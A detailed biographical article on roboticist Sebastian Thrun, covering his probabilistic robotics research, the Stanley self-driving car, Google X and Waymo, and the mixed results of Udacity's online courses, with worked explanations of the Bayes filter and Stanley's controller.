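# Sebastian Thrun: His Career in Robotics, Self-Driving Cars, Online Education and Aviation, and His Views on AI

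## Who is Sebastian Thrun, and what research made his name?

Sebastian Thrun (born 14 May 1967 in Solingen, West Germany) is a German-American computer scientist and entrepreneur. His research is in robotics, particularly the statistical methods that let a robot act sensibly when its sensors are unreliable. Outside the field, people mostly know him for his later work on the Stanford car that won a driverless desert race in 2005, the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, and the online-course company Udacity. He is an adjunct professor at Stanford University.

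| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Intermediate diploma, University of Hildesheim |
| 1993 | Diploma, University of Bonn |
| 1995 | Doctorate, Bonn; research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh |
| 1997 | The robot Rhino guides visitors through a museum in Bonn |
| 1998 | Assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon; the robot Minerva works at the Smithsonian |
| 2003 | Move to Stanford |
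| 2005 | Stanford's car Stanley wins the DARPA Grand Challenge; the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* appears |
| 2009 | Google begins Project Chauffeur, its self-driving car project (Waymo from 2016) |
| 2011 | Free online AI course with about 160,000 students |
| 2012 | Udacity opens (Accenture buys it in 2024) |
| 2010s | Kitty Hawk, a developer of electric vertical take-off aircraft, with Thrun as chief executive |
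| 2026 | Thrun names his new robotics company, Dulo |

### Education and thesis

Thrun studied computer science, economics and medicine at Hildesheim, then moved to Bonn, where he earned a diploma and a doctorate in computer science and statistics. Lindner writes in *The robot man* (2014) that Thrun had just turned 18 when his best friend died in a car accident, and Thrun has often brought up that death when explaining why he wants cars to drive themselves.

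Armin Cremers in Bonn and Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon supervised Thrun's doctorate, which studied how a neural network can learn from few examples. This matters for robots because they have to collect their examples by driving around and running into obstacles.

A simple curve illustrates the idea. Suppose a function equals 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. A learner given only those two points will probably draw a flat line between them. If it also knows that the slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, it has to draw a hump instead, and the simplest curve that fits is x − x². Slopes thus give the learner more information without requiring more examples, if it can get them from another source.

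Mitchell and Thrun, in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, got them from networks that the robot had trained earlier. These networks predict what each action does to the robot's surroundings, whatever the current task happens to be. For every practice run on a new task, the algorithm then takes three steps:

1. *Explain.* It uses the old networks to predict, after the fact, the run that the robot has just made.
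2. *Analyze.* It differentiates that prediction with the chain rule. The result is how much the final reward would have changed if the robot had stood slightly differently at each earlier moment.
3. *Learn.* It fits the new function to the observed rewards and to these slopes together.

Bad predictions give bad slopes, so the algorithm weights each slope by how well the old networks predicted the actual run. The accuracies are multiplied across steps, so a slope that rests on three steps, each predicted with accuracy 0.9, gets a weight of 0.73. In a simulated navigation task, the method beat learning from rewards alone, and its advantage shrank gradually as Mitchell and Thrun substituted worse prediction networks. The simulation had no sensor noise, and each curve averages only three runs. Mitchell and Thrun called it an open question how generally the method works, because the weighting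 rule is a heuristic.

In a harder test, described in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, Thrun trained programs to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in photographs. Some of the programs could also draw on 100 pictures each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book. A network had learned from those pictures to judge whether two images show the same object, and the slopes of its output indicate which changes in an image matter and which (lighting, rotation) do not. With one picture each of the shoe and the sunglasses, ordinary network training classified 59.7% of new pictures correctly and the thesis method 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap narrowed with 20 training examples, to 88.4% for ordinary training and 90.8% for the thesis method.

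Two other ways of reusing the old pictures scored 74.4% and 75.2% on the single-picture test, so the gain there came from the reuse, not specifically from the slopes.

The thesis became a book, Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning* (1996), which also applies the method to chess. In the foreword, Mitchell wrote that he found it hard to imagine a future for machine learning without this kind of reuse. He was right, but the technique itself did not catch on, and hardly anyone fits slopes today. The usual practice is to train one large network on broad data and adapt it to the task at hand.

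Thrun joined Carnegie Mellon as a research scientist in 1995 and became an assistant professor and head of its Robot Learning Laboratory in 1998. In 2002 he received an endowed chair funded by the Italian company Finmeccanica. Thrun writes on his current web page that he also helped found the university's Center for Automated Learning and Discovery, which later became the Machine Learning Department, and co-chaired its first master's program.

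### The Bayes filter

Thrun made his name in a different line of work, probabilistic robotics, which began with the problem of working out where a robot is. Counting wheel turns is unreliable because wheels slip and the errors add up. Sensors help, but one stretch of corridor looks much like another. In probabilistic robotics, the program keeps a probability for every possible position and uses a rule called the Bayes filter to update them all as the robot moves and senses. A program that keeps only a single best guess has little way to recover once that guess is wrong.

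Write Bel(x) for the probability that the robot is at position x (the "belief", in the field's vocabulary). The filter alternates between two steps. After a movement a:

Bel′(x) = Σ P(x | y, a) · Bel(y), summed over all positions y

In words: to find how likely the robot is to be at x now, take every place y where it might have been, multiply the probability of that place by the chance that the movement leads from y to x, and add up. After a sensor reading s:

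Bel(x) = α · P(s | x) · Bel′(x)

Each position's probability gets multiplied by the chance of seeing that reading from there. The factor α rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a robot is in a circular corridor of ten cells, with doors at cells 1, 2 and 5. Its sensor reads "door" with probability 0.8 at a door and 0.2 elsewhere. The robot could start anywhere, so each cell has probability 1/10. Then the sensor reads "door". The three door cells get weight 0.8 each and the other seven get 0.2 each, for a total of 3.8. Each door cell now has probability 0.8/3.8 = 4/19, or about 0.21, and each other cell has probability 1/19. The robot moves exactly one cell forward, which shifts all the probabilities forward one cell. Then the sensor reads "door" again.

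| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first "door" | 4/19 | 4/19 | 1/19 | 1/19 | 4/19 | 1/19 | 1/19 |
| After the move | 1/19 | 4/19 | 4/19 | 1/19 | 1/19 | 4/19 | 1/19 |
| After second "door" | 4/37 | 16/37 | 4/37 | 1/37 | 4/37 | 4/37 | 1/37 |

Cell 2 ends up with a probability of 16/37, or 0.43, four times that of the next most likely cells, because it is the only door with another door right behind it. Neither reading alone could have singled it out, and the program never had to commit to a guess along the way. The first formula also accounts for the fact that real movements are not exact. If the wheels spun in place one time in ten, cell 2 would end at 0.41.

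All this depends on the Markov assumption that, once the robot's position is known, earlier readings add no information about the next one. This is roughly true in a building where nothing else moves.

Thrun did not invent the filter. Rudolf Kalman published a famous special case in 1960, and in the mid-1990s several groups, including Wolfram Burgard's in Bonn, used the general version to estimate robots' positions.

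### Monte Carlo localization and SLAM

A grid of ten cells is easy to compute, but a real building needs a fine grid in three dimensions (two for the robot's position and one for the direction it faces), which makes the calculation too slow. Kalman's version is fast but describes the position with a single bell curve, so it cannot represent a robot that could be at any one of three doors. In May 1999, *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, by Dellaert, Fox and colleagues, presented a way around both problems. A second paper, *Monte Carlo Localization*, by Fox, Burgard and colleagues, followed the same year. Thrun is the last of the four authors on both.

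The method replaces the grid with a set of weighted samples, each a possible position of the robot. When the robot moves, the program draws samples from the old set, choosing those with higher weights more often, and shifts each by the commanded movement plus a random error. When a reading comes in, the program multiplies each sample's weight by the probability of that reading at that position, then rescales the weights. The program therefore does more of its computing for positions where the robot is more likely to be. In the corridor example with 1,000 samples, about 432 would be in cell 2 after the next draw.

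A finite cloud of samples can end up with none near the robot's true position, so the program keeps adding a few random ones so that a lost robot can find its place again. The program also uses fewer samples as the robot's position becomes more certain.

Fox and colleagues' sampling method, using 5,000 samples, needed about a tenth of the memory of the best grid program, which used 20 cm cells. Before the robot had worked out its position, the grid program took up to 120 seconds to process one sensor scan, while the sampling method took under 3. After that, the two were about equally fast. The grid program would have needed 4 cm cells to match the sampling method's accuracy, and the computers of the day couldn't handle that many cells. The comparison used recorded data from real robots, and it was a fair test because the grid program was largely Burgard's and Fox's own earlier work.

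The sampling method was not new either. Statisticians and computer-vision researchers already had it under other names, which Fox and colleagues list. The contribution was applying it to robot localization, and it proved durable. The second paper won a 2017 Classic Paper Award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), according to Synced's *Monte Carlo Localization* (2017).

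A robot without a map faces a circular problem called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM): it needs the map to find its position and its position to draw the map. In principle the Bayes filter still applies, with the map added to the unknowns. But if the map contains 1,000 numbers, the filter works in 1,003 dimensions, and the errors are linked because a mistake about the robot's position shifts every landmark it sees from there. Kalman filters handled this for a few hundred landmarks, but the computation grew with the square of their number. They also required the robot to recognize each landmark individually, so it had to identify which door it was seeing, not just that it was seeing a door.

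Thrun, Fox and Burgard tried another approach in 1998. Their program estimates the robot's path from a provisional map, redraws the map from that path, and repeats until the two agree. Two later methods, FastSLAM and GraphSLAM, have lasted better. FastSLAM gives each sample a guess at the robot's complete path and its own map. Once a path is fixed, each landmark's position can be estimated independently with a small filter. GraphSLAM treats every movement and sighting as a spring between two points and looks for the layout that strains the springs least.

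### Rhino, Minerva and Nursebot

This research was tested publicly in museums. In May 1997 Rhino, a robot from Bonn, gave tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days. Thrun had been in Pittsburgh for two years by then, but he co-wrote the report on the tours, *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (1999), with Burgard, Cremers and five other colleagues.

The Markov assumption failed badly in the museum, where at times more than a hundred people surrounded the robot and blocked its sensors. Some lined up to look like a wall, and others tried to herd it towards a staircase. The team used only the readings that sharpened the current position estimate and discarded the rest, which worked even when people corrupted more than half of all readings. This method departs from the Bayes filter and carries a risk, because a program that ignores whatever contradicts its estimate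 may keep a wrong one. Neither laser nor sonar detects glass cases reliably, so the team drew them into the map by hand.

Rhino ran for 47 hours and covered 18.6 km. It guided more than 2,000 visitors in the building and 2,060 over the web. Burgard and colleagues count six collisions, all slow and harmless. One happened because the software's estimate of the robot's position was not accurate enough. The others came from hardware faults, often flat batteries, and gaps in the hand-drawn map. The robot fulfilled all but six of 2,400 requests (99.75%). The museum's director estimated that attendance rose by at least 50%. Visitors didn't care much about the navigation, but they liked the horn, which Rhino blew at anyone in its way, and kept stepping in front of the robot to hear it again.

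Minerva followed at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in 1998, and this time Thrun was the paper's lead author. *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000) reports that in two weeks the robot covered more than 44 km in a museum that nobody had altered for it. It reached speeds of up to 163 cm per second, twice Rhino's top speed, and encountered about 50,000 people. Minerva also used probabilities to choose its routes. A robot has nothing to measure against in the middle of a wide hall, so the planner favored paths near recognizable features, much as a ship's captain without instruments keeps the coast in sight.

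Nursebot, the third of these robots, was meant for old people. Lindner describes a machine that would fetch food from the fridge or remind them to take their medicine. According to Thrun's own page, it worked in nursing and residential facilities but remained a research project.

### The textbook, and what is left of the methods

MIT Press published *Probabilistic Robotics*, by Thrun, Burgard and Fox, in 2005. By then, each of the three ran a laboratory: Thrun at Stanford, Burgard in Freiburg, and Fox at the University of Washington in Seattle. The book is about 650 pages long and progresses from the Bayes filter through localization and mapping to planning under uncertainty, with separate chapters on GraphSLAM and FastSLAM.

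The localization work was a joint product of Bonn and Pittsburgh. Before anyone in the group used samples, Burgard and Fox had built the fine-grained grid localization that Rhino used to navigate. Burgard is first author on the Rhino paper, Fox on one of the two sampling papers, and Frank Dellaert, Thrun's doctoral student, on the other. Thrun co-authored all of these papers and led Minerva.

Neural networks have since taken over much of this work. From about 2012, deep networks replaced hand-built models for recognizing objects. Many robots that grasp things now use networks trained to turn camera images directly into arm movements. In 2024, Tesla replaced much of the hand-written driving code in its driver-assistance software with a network.

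Localization has changed less. Nav2, the navigation package for the open-source Robot Operating System, still includes Monte Carlo localization. Drone autopilots use Kalman filters to combine satellite positions with motion sensor readings. Many SLAM programs use a network to match images, then compute the geometry with an optimizer similar to GraphSLAM. Learning is used for the images because of the P(s | x) term in the second formula above. An engineer can write that term down in an afternoon for a laser beam and a wall, but nobody can write it down for a camera image of a crowded street. Networks are also taking over some of the geometry, and some recent ones compute camera positions and 3D structure directly from pictures.

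### Honors

In 2007, at age 39, Thrun joined both the US National Academy of Engineering, which elected him for his contributions to probabilistic robotics, and the Leopoldina, the German academy of sciences. In 2011 he won the Max Planck Research Award, given that year for work on intelligent systems, and the first Feigenbaum Prize, which the AAAI awards for experimental AI research. In 2024 he received the first Lamarr Award, which he says was for pioneering contributions to AI.

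The Milestone Award that Thrun received in 2020 from ICRA, the big annual robotics conference, honors an influential paper from the conference about two decades earlier. That fits the 1999 Monte Carlo localization paper much better than the lifetime achievement his current page cites. His CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for young faculty, ran from March 1999 to February 2003, according to an older page of his. Some biographies date the award to 2003, the year the grant ended.

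## How did Stanley win, and what did Thrun start at Google?

Thrun left Carnegie Mellon for Stanford in 2003. A year later he re-established the Stanford AI Lab. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had founded the lab in 1963, and it had dissolved into the computer science department in 1980. Thrun directed the lab, and Stanford made him a full professor in 2007.

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started. Carnegie Mellon's went the farthest, about 7 miles, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006). DARPA doubled the prize and scheduled a second race for October 2005, which Stanford entered.

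### How Stanley drove

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with electronic controls, a roof rack full of sensors and six computers in the trunk, two of which sat idle during the race. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) write in *Stanley* that the team treated the race as a software problem. DARPA had told all competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course. Two hours before the start, it gave them the route as 2,935 GPS points, with a corridor width and a speed limit for each stretch. With the route set, the car had to stay on the road and avoid rocks and posts at speed.

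Thrun now tells this part of the story more sharply. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *Seven lessons for every robotics founder from the ‘godfather of self-driving cars’* (2026), he says 195 of the 196 competing teams were hardware teams that rebuilt their vehicles when a rental car would have done. That is surely an exaggeration, since only 195 teams entered and all of them had heard about the pickup.

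Five lasers on Stanley's roof each swept a line across the ground ahead, and the lines built up a three-dimensional picture as the car moved. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm.

This rule failed on flat ground. The software calculated each point's height from an estimate of the car's tilt, and at 22 m a half-degree error moves a point up or down by about 19 cm. Two scans of the same smooth road could therefore show an obstacle that did not exist. On labeled data, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked, enough to force the car off the road. Sensors accurate enough to prevent this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

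The team noticed that two points scanned almost simultaneously had nearly the same tilt error, so their height difference was reliable. Points scanned further apart in time had more drift between them. The software therefore modeled the error in each height difference as a bell curve whose variance grew in proportion to the time between the two measurements. It marked an obstacle only if drift was unlikely to explain the difference.

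To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The team labeled everything under the wheels "drivable" and a strip on either side "obstacle", then had a program adjust one parameter at a time and keep changes that improved the match with these labels. On separate test data, the statistical test and the tuning together cut the share of drivable ground marked as blocked from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of roadside ground marked as blocked barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from ignoring obstacles. The roadside share was low even before the changes because most of the roadside was flat too. Thrun and colleagues don't report how much the test and the tuning each contributed.

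**Camera.** The lasers detected obstacles up to about 22 m away, which is far enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team thought it needed to reach 35 mph. A camera can see much further. However, the color of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so nobody could program its appearance in advance.

Stanley's software learned what drivable road looked like while the car was moving. It used laser data to identify a drivable patch of ground 10 to 20 m ahead, found the same patch in the camera image, and used its pixels as examples of road. It summarized their colors as a few bell curves, then looked for similar colors further away, often as far as 70 m. When the road changed gradually, the program adjusted the existing curves. When the colors were new, it added a curve and dropped the one with the least support. In one test, the car went from pavement onto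 grass and the program adapted in under a second.

In the same test, the program classed the grass as undrivable until the car was on it, although the car could drive there perfectly well. Because of this weakness, the team let the camera control only the speed. If the program did not detect 40 m of clear road ahead, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers.

**Steering and speed.** A Kalman filter, the bell-curve version of the Bayes filter, estimated the car's position 100 times a second. A planner chose a path, and a short formula kept the car on it:

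steering angle = ψ + arctan(k · x / u)

Here ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the sideways distance from the front wheels to the path, u is the speed and k is a constant. The first term turns the wheels parallel to the path and the second turns them towards it, more gently at high speed. With k = 1, a car 1 m off the path at 10 m per second steers an extra 5.7° towards it. Small errors shrink exponentially, so 1 m becomes 37 cm after one second and 14 cm after two. Robotics courses still teach this formula as the Stanley controller.

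The car also slowed down after hitting a rut and only gradually sped up again, because ruts tend to come in groups. The team took the settings for this from recordings of a person driving on rough ground.

### The 2005 race

In December 2004, a person had to take over from Stanley about once a mile. By July 2005, this had fallen to once every 20 miles, and Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure.

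Twenty-three vehicles started the race on 8 October 2005, and five completed the 132-mile (212 km) course. The Carnegie Mellon times below come from Carnegie Mellon Today's *Sandstorm and H1ghlander Take Second and Third in DARPA Grand Challenge*. The last two times are calculated from DARPA's average speeds.

| Place | Vehicle or team | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stanley (Stanford) | 6 h 53 min 58 s | 19.1 mph |
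| 2 | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon) | 7 h 4 min 50 s | 18.6 mph |
| 3 | H1ghlander (Carnegie Mellon) | 7 h 14 min | 18.2 mph |
| 4 | Gray Team | about 7½ h | 17.5 mph |
| 5 | TerraMax | about 13 h | 10.2 mph |

Stanley won the $2 million prize by just under 11 minutes. Early in the race, its laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, which put phantom obstacles on its map. Stanley swerved hard around four of them and once drove up onto the bank beside the road. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain descent with a sheer drop, Stanley drove an average of 66 cm to the right of the center of DARPA's corridor. Thrun and his colleagues think a car blindly following the GPS points would probably not have made it through.

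Stanley may have won because of its camera. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it, Stanley could not have exceeded 25 mph and would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

Stanford was also lucky. H1ghlander started first and stayed ahead of Stanley on the road for 101 miles, but it lost engine power during the race, and for twelve years nobody knew why. Robohub (2017) reported that the cause was a small fuel-injection controller, which a rollover may have damaged and which cut the engine's power when someone pressed on it. With full engine power, H1ghlander might well have won, although Stanley would still have shown that the software worked.

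Thrun's web page says that he "built" Stanley. He led the team, but the paper about the car has 30 authors, including nine from Volkswagen and five from Intel. Michael Montemerlo, who had worked on FastSLAM as Thrun's doctoral student, led the software development.

### Junior and the city race

Stanley could not drive in traffic. It did not have to handle moving vehicles on the course, because DARPA paused the slower robot whenever a faster one caught up. The next race, the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, took place on streets with other cars, where the robots had to merge, park and take turns at intersections. Stanford entered a Volkswagen Passat named Junior, which won $1 million for finishing second to Carnegie Mellon's Boss.

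Six cars finished. DARPA has published two accounts of how Boss and Junior crossed the line. On its current page, Boss finished first and Junior 19 minutes later. On an older page, Junior finished first and Boss a minute later. The order at the line did not settle the placing, because the judges also compared run times and violations of California's traffic rules. The 19 minutes are probably the difference in driving time, since according to the Stanford Racing Team's log, Junior averaged 13.7 mph and Boss about 1 mph more, which works out to roughly 17 minutes over the distance.

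### Street View and Project Chauffeur

Thrun came to Google through VuTool, a system he and his students had developed at Stanford to turn pictures from a moving car into a continuous view of a street. Google acquired VuTool and launched Street View in 2007. Thrun's Stanford page presents Street View as VuTool under a new name, while Fortune (2010) called him its co-inventor. "Co-inventor" is closer, because Google had also funded Marc Levoy's CityBlock, another Stanford street-photography project that contributed to Street View.

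In 2009 Google started Project Chauffeur with Thrun in charge. Thrun says he was a "doubter" about self-driving cars in the early days. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the team two goals: to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person touching the controls.

Google made the project public in October 2010. By then its seven cars had covered 140,000 miles with occasional human control and 1,000 miles with none, VentureBeat reported. They had driven down San Francisco's steep, crooked Lombard Street, along the Pacific Coast Highway and around Lake Tahoe, always with a trained operator in the car. The only accident happened when another driver hit a Google car stopped at a traffic light.

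Google's cars had the advantage of detailed maps, which Stanley lacked. People drove the routes first, and Google's data centers turned the recordings into maps. When the cars drove themselves, their software matched sensor readings to the maps, much as Thrun's museum robots had done indoors.

Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) quotes Thrun's forecast that deployment was more than eight years away. That was a good forecast, since Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix eight years and two months later, in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver in the car. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020.

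The team disagreed about what to build. Thrun told Bessemer Venture Partners that he leaned towards a system for highways, which a carmaker could sell and Google could extend step by step. Page wanted "an end-to-end robotaxi system". Carmakers offered to license the technology, but Thrun turned them down with Page and Brin's support. He now thinks that the incremental path is "hard" and that Page was right, because a large goal attracts talent and money.

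Google had a more practical reason that Thrun's account leaves out. It did develop a highway driving system and lent it to employees for their commutes. In 2013 tests, cameras recorded some of them napping or putting on makeup at up to 56 mph, so the company gave up on designs that rely on a person to take over. The robotaxi plan also needed an owner who could lose money for more than a decade, so its success is weak evidence that other founders should skip the small steps.

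### Google X

Chauffeur was the first project of Google X, a laboratory for risky long-term ideas that Google set up around 2010 with Thrun as its first head. Three other projects from his time there had very different outcomes.

Google Glass was a small computer with a camera and a display, worn like glasses. Google showed it in 2012 and sold it to early users for $1,500. People disliked that a wearer might be filming them, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. A version for factories and warehouses lasted until 2023. Thrun says that the team had no purpose in mind for Glass. He described it as a computer on your nose, and the answer was "We don't know" when people asked what it was for.

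Loon was meant to bring the internet to remote areas from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons worked, and in 2020 they carried a commercial service in Kenya. Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed Loon in 2021 because it saw no way to make the service cheap enough.

Google Brain was by far the most important of the three. It began in 2011 as a project to train very large neural networks and became known in 2012 for a network that learned to detect cats from unlabeled YouTube images. Members of the team later helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

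Thrun claims on his web page that he co-founded Google Brain, but Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado are usually named as its founders. Ng, a Stanford colleague, has credited Thrun with encouraging him to take the idea to Larry Page. Thrun ran the laboratory that housed Brain, so he was more a sponsor of the project than one of its builders. He had also left Google years before the transformer was introduced. He claims only that he "helped found" Loon, which is easier to accept.

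Thrun's page says that he "founded" the laboratory. Other accounts call him a co-founder and name different people alongside him: Yoky Matsuoka, a roboticist who joined at the start, Astro Teller, who took over from Thrun and still runs X, or Anthony Levandowski from the car project. The lists differ partly because X grew out of Chauffeur and had no clear founding day. Page and Brin also wanted the laboratory and paid for it. It is accurate to call Thrun the laboratory's first head and fair to call him a co-founder.

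### Who built the cars, and when Thrun left

Chauffeur can more fairly be called Thrun's own project, and Robohub called it his "brainchild" in 2010. A group did the engineering from the start, and much of the group came from the DARPA races. Google's announcement, which Metasurfing (2010) reposted, named three engineers: Montemerlo, Chris Urmson and Levandowski.

Urmson had been the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that beat Junior in 2007. At Google he ran the day-to-day engineering, succeeded Thrun as head of the project, and stayed until 2016.

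Levandowski had built a driverless motorcycle for the desert race and a Prius that delivered a pizza with nobody in the car. He worked on the cars' hardware, especially the laser sensors. He left in 2016 to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought. Waymo then sued Uber over stolen designs. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

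Dmitri Dolgov co-wrote *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) with Levandowski, Thrun and others. He had worked on the software that planned Junior's path through parking lots. He joined Chauffeur at the beginning, led its software, and has been Waymo's co-chief executive since 2021. Of this group, he has done the most to turn the project into a working service.

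Thrun most likely left Google in stages, which would explain why some accounts date his departure to 2012 and others to 2014. From 2012 he spent most of his time on Udacity, and he handed X to Teller and the self-driving car project to Urmson. He kept a part-time position at Google until about 2014. Bessemer Venture Partners' statement that he left Waymo in 2014 to found Udacity can't be right as it stands, because Udacity opened in 2012 and the name Waymo dates from 2016.

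### Waymo in late 2026

When Thrun left, the project had no paying passengers. In March 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US markets, twice as many as a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year. Its blog posts up to late October contain no newer count.

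Waymo has since added San Diego, Tampa, Las Vegas and Nashville to the ten markets, for a total of at least 14. It is also preparing services in Madrid and in Toronto, where it aims to carry its first riders in 2028. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is about 1,900 times the distance Thrun's team had covered, with operators on board, when Google revealed the project in 2010.

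## What became of Udacity, Kitty Hawk and his later companies?

Thrun was still running Google X when he began the work that drew him away from Google. In 2011 he heard Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy teaches mathematics through free videos, describe how the lessons reached tens of millions of people. Thrun was about to teach an AI course to around 200 students at Stanford. He told Lashinsky (2014), in *Online education, rebooted*, that he suggested putting it online to his co-teacher Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. They sent a message to 1,000 people, expecting 500 to respond, and about 160,000 signed up.

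The idea was that a good university course costs hardly more to teach to 100,000 people than to 200, so almost anyone could take one. Thrun spent much of the next decade finding out how far this was true.

### The 2011 course

Most of the 160,000 people who signed up soon left. By Thrun's count in *News & Views item* (2012), 46,000 handed in the first homework, 23,000 the midterm exam and 20,000 the final. One in eight of those who signed up finished, or 43% of those who did the first homework. The second figure is fairer, since signing up was free and took a minute.

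Thrun told Lashinsky that the online students outdid his classroom, whose best student came in 413th. All 248 people with perfect scores took the course online, according to Simply Statistics' *The end of in-class lectures is closer than I thought* (2012). But only 175 students took the course on campus, as EdSurge's *Hardly Artificial Interest* reported. If they had been as good as the 20,000 online finishers, three or four would have made the top 412. None did, so the best online students were probably stronger. That is unsurprising, since they were also the most persistent people in a huge crowd that included working engineers.

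The cost was the more important result. Thrun put it at under 60 cents per student, which comes to less than $5 for each person who finished.

Thrun founded Udacity with David Stavens, who had worked on Stanley, and Mike Sokolsky, another Stanford roboticist. He put in $200,000 of his own money and gave up his tenure. The first two courses opened in February 2012. Students built a search engine in one and programmed a robotic car in the other, which Thrun taught. Within weeks, 90,000 people had enrolled.

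Thrun did more than anyone to make MOOCs, the massive open online courses that anyone can take, famous, but he did not invent them. His Stanford page credits Udacity with pioneering MOOCs, though the word dates from 2008, when two Canadian educators, George Siemens and Stephen Downes, opened one of their courses to the public. Stanford put two other computer science courses online in the same fall as Thrun's, and the three drew more than 300,000 registrations, according to Communications of the ACM. Andrew Ng, who taught one of the other courses, went on to co-found Udacity's rival Coursera.

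### The San José experiment

In January 2013 Udacity and San José State University, with encouragement from California's governor, tried online teaching on students who struggle. They offered three courses for college credit: remedial algebra, college algebra and elementary statistics. This was a harder test than a free AI course, because people who finish one for fun would probably learn from a good book too. The university's professors created the material, and students watched videos, solved problems on Udacity's website and could ask for help online.

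Just under 300 students enrolled. About half attended San José State, and many of the others were in high school, including a group from a school where 79% of pupils were economically disadvantaged. Every San José State student in the remedial course had already failed it once.

Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), in *Preliminary Summary SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, analyzed 213 students after removing dropouts and unusable records. Only 71 of them, a third, passed with a C or better. The table sets their spring results beside those of a second round that summer and the campus averages, both from *SJSU Plus* by the university's provost, Junn (2013).

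| Course | Spring online, San José students | Spring online, others | Summer online, everyone | Campus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 29.8% | 17.6% | 29.8% | 45.5% |
| College algebra | 50.0% | 11.9% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| Elementary statistics | 54.3% | 48.7% | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| General psychology | – | – | 67.3% | 83.0% |
| Introductory programming | – | – | 70.4% | 67.6% |

The first news reports made the spring results look even worse than they were. The Hechinger Report compared a 29% pass rate in remedial algebra with 80% on campus, but it was comparing students who had failed before with the regular class. The table instead uses 45.5%, the average for students who repeated the course on campus between 2004 and 2009, which reduces the gap from about 50 points to 16.

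In college algebra, the San José group had only 16 students, so two more passes would have brought it close to the campus average. The statistics result is harder to excuse. Nineteen of 35 San José students passed, compared with the 27 expected at the campus average rate, and the history of failing doesn't obviously apply to them.

Effort predicted who passed better than age, sex, subject or any other variable. Of the students who did at least the median number of problems, 56% passed, compared with 10% of the rest. This doesn't prove that doing more problems would have helped the others pass, because students who are lost stop handing in work. Firmin and colleagues also found that many students didn't know online help existed.

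In July 2013 the university suspended the courses (Los Angeles Times, *San Jose State suspends collaboration with online provider*, 2013). President Mohammad Qayoumi and the provost called the suspension a joint decision to study the data, and pointed out that they had deliberately chosen at-risk students (Junn and Qayoumi, *SJSU Plus Announcement*, 2013).

Summer pass rates in college algebra and statistics were above the campus averages. In August, Thrun told eCampus News (2013), "I think we've found the magic formula."

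Udacity had improved the courses by redoing much of the material, adding hints and warning students earlier when they fell behind. But the students had changed much more, because Udacity had opened the summer courses to anyone. Of the 2,091 people who enrolled, 53% already had a degree and 4% had a doctorate, according to Thrun's *Update on our SJSU Plus Summer Pilot* (2013). e-Literate, a blog about education technology, warned at the time against comparing the summer students with the earlier ones.

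The pass rates also leave out students who dropped the course, and the university had made dropping easier. The share of students who stayed fell from 83% in spring to 60% in summer. If the statistics course lost students at the average rate in both terms, the share of starters who passed rose from about 42% to 50%, while the published pass rate rose from 50.5% to 83%.

Results in remedial algebra, the course for the people Thrun most wanted to reach, barely changed. He blamed the format, in which students who failed the first midterm could not continue, while campus students got several chances. He may have been right, but Udacity never got to test this because the partnership wound down instead of resuming in January 2014, as the university had planned.

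Online teaching may still work for such students. In *An Examination of the Outcomes of a Brief and Innovative Partnership*, Woodhead, Brown and colleagues (2017), who all worked at San José State, compared the Udacity versions of statistics and psychology with campus classes and with online courses the university had redesigned. The redesigned courses had about the same pass rates as the campus ones, and the researchers concluded that the mode of delivery did not matter significantly. If so, the trouble came from a rushed first version and from which students took it.

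### "A lousy product"

Three months after the magic formula, Thrun told Fast Company, "We have a lousy product." *Udacity's U-Turn* (Corcoran, 2013) attributed his change of view to the number of students who dropped out. "We don't educate people as others wished, or as I wished," Thrun said. The Fast Company profile called him the "godfather of free online education", a title that Hack Education (2013) found "strange and unsettling" for a man whose forecasts about universities had alarmed many teachers.

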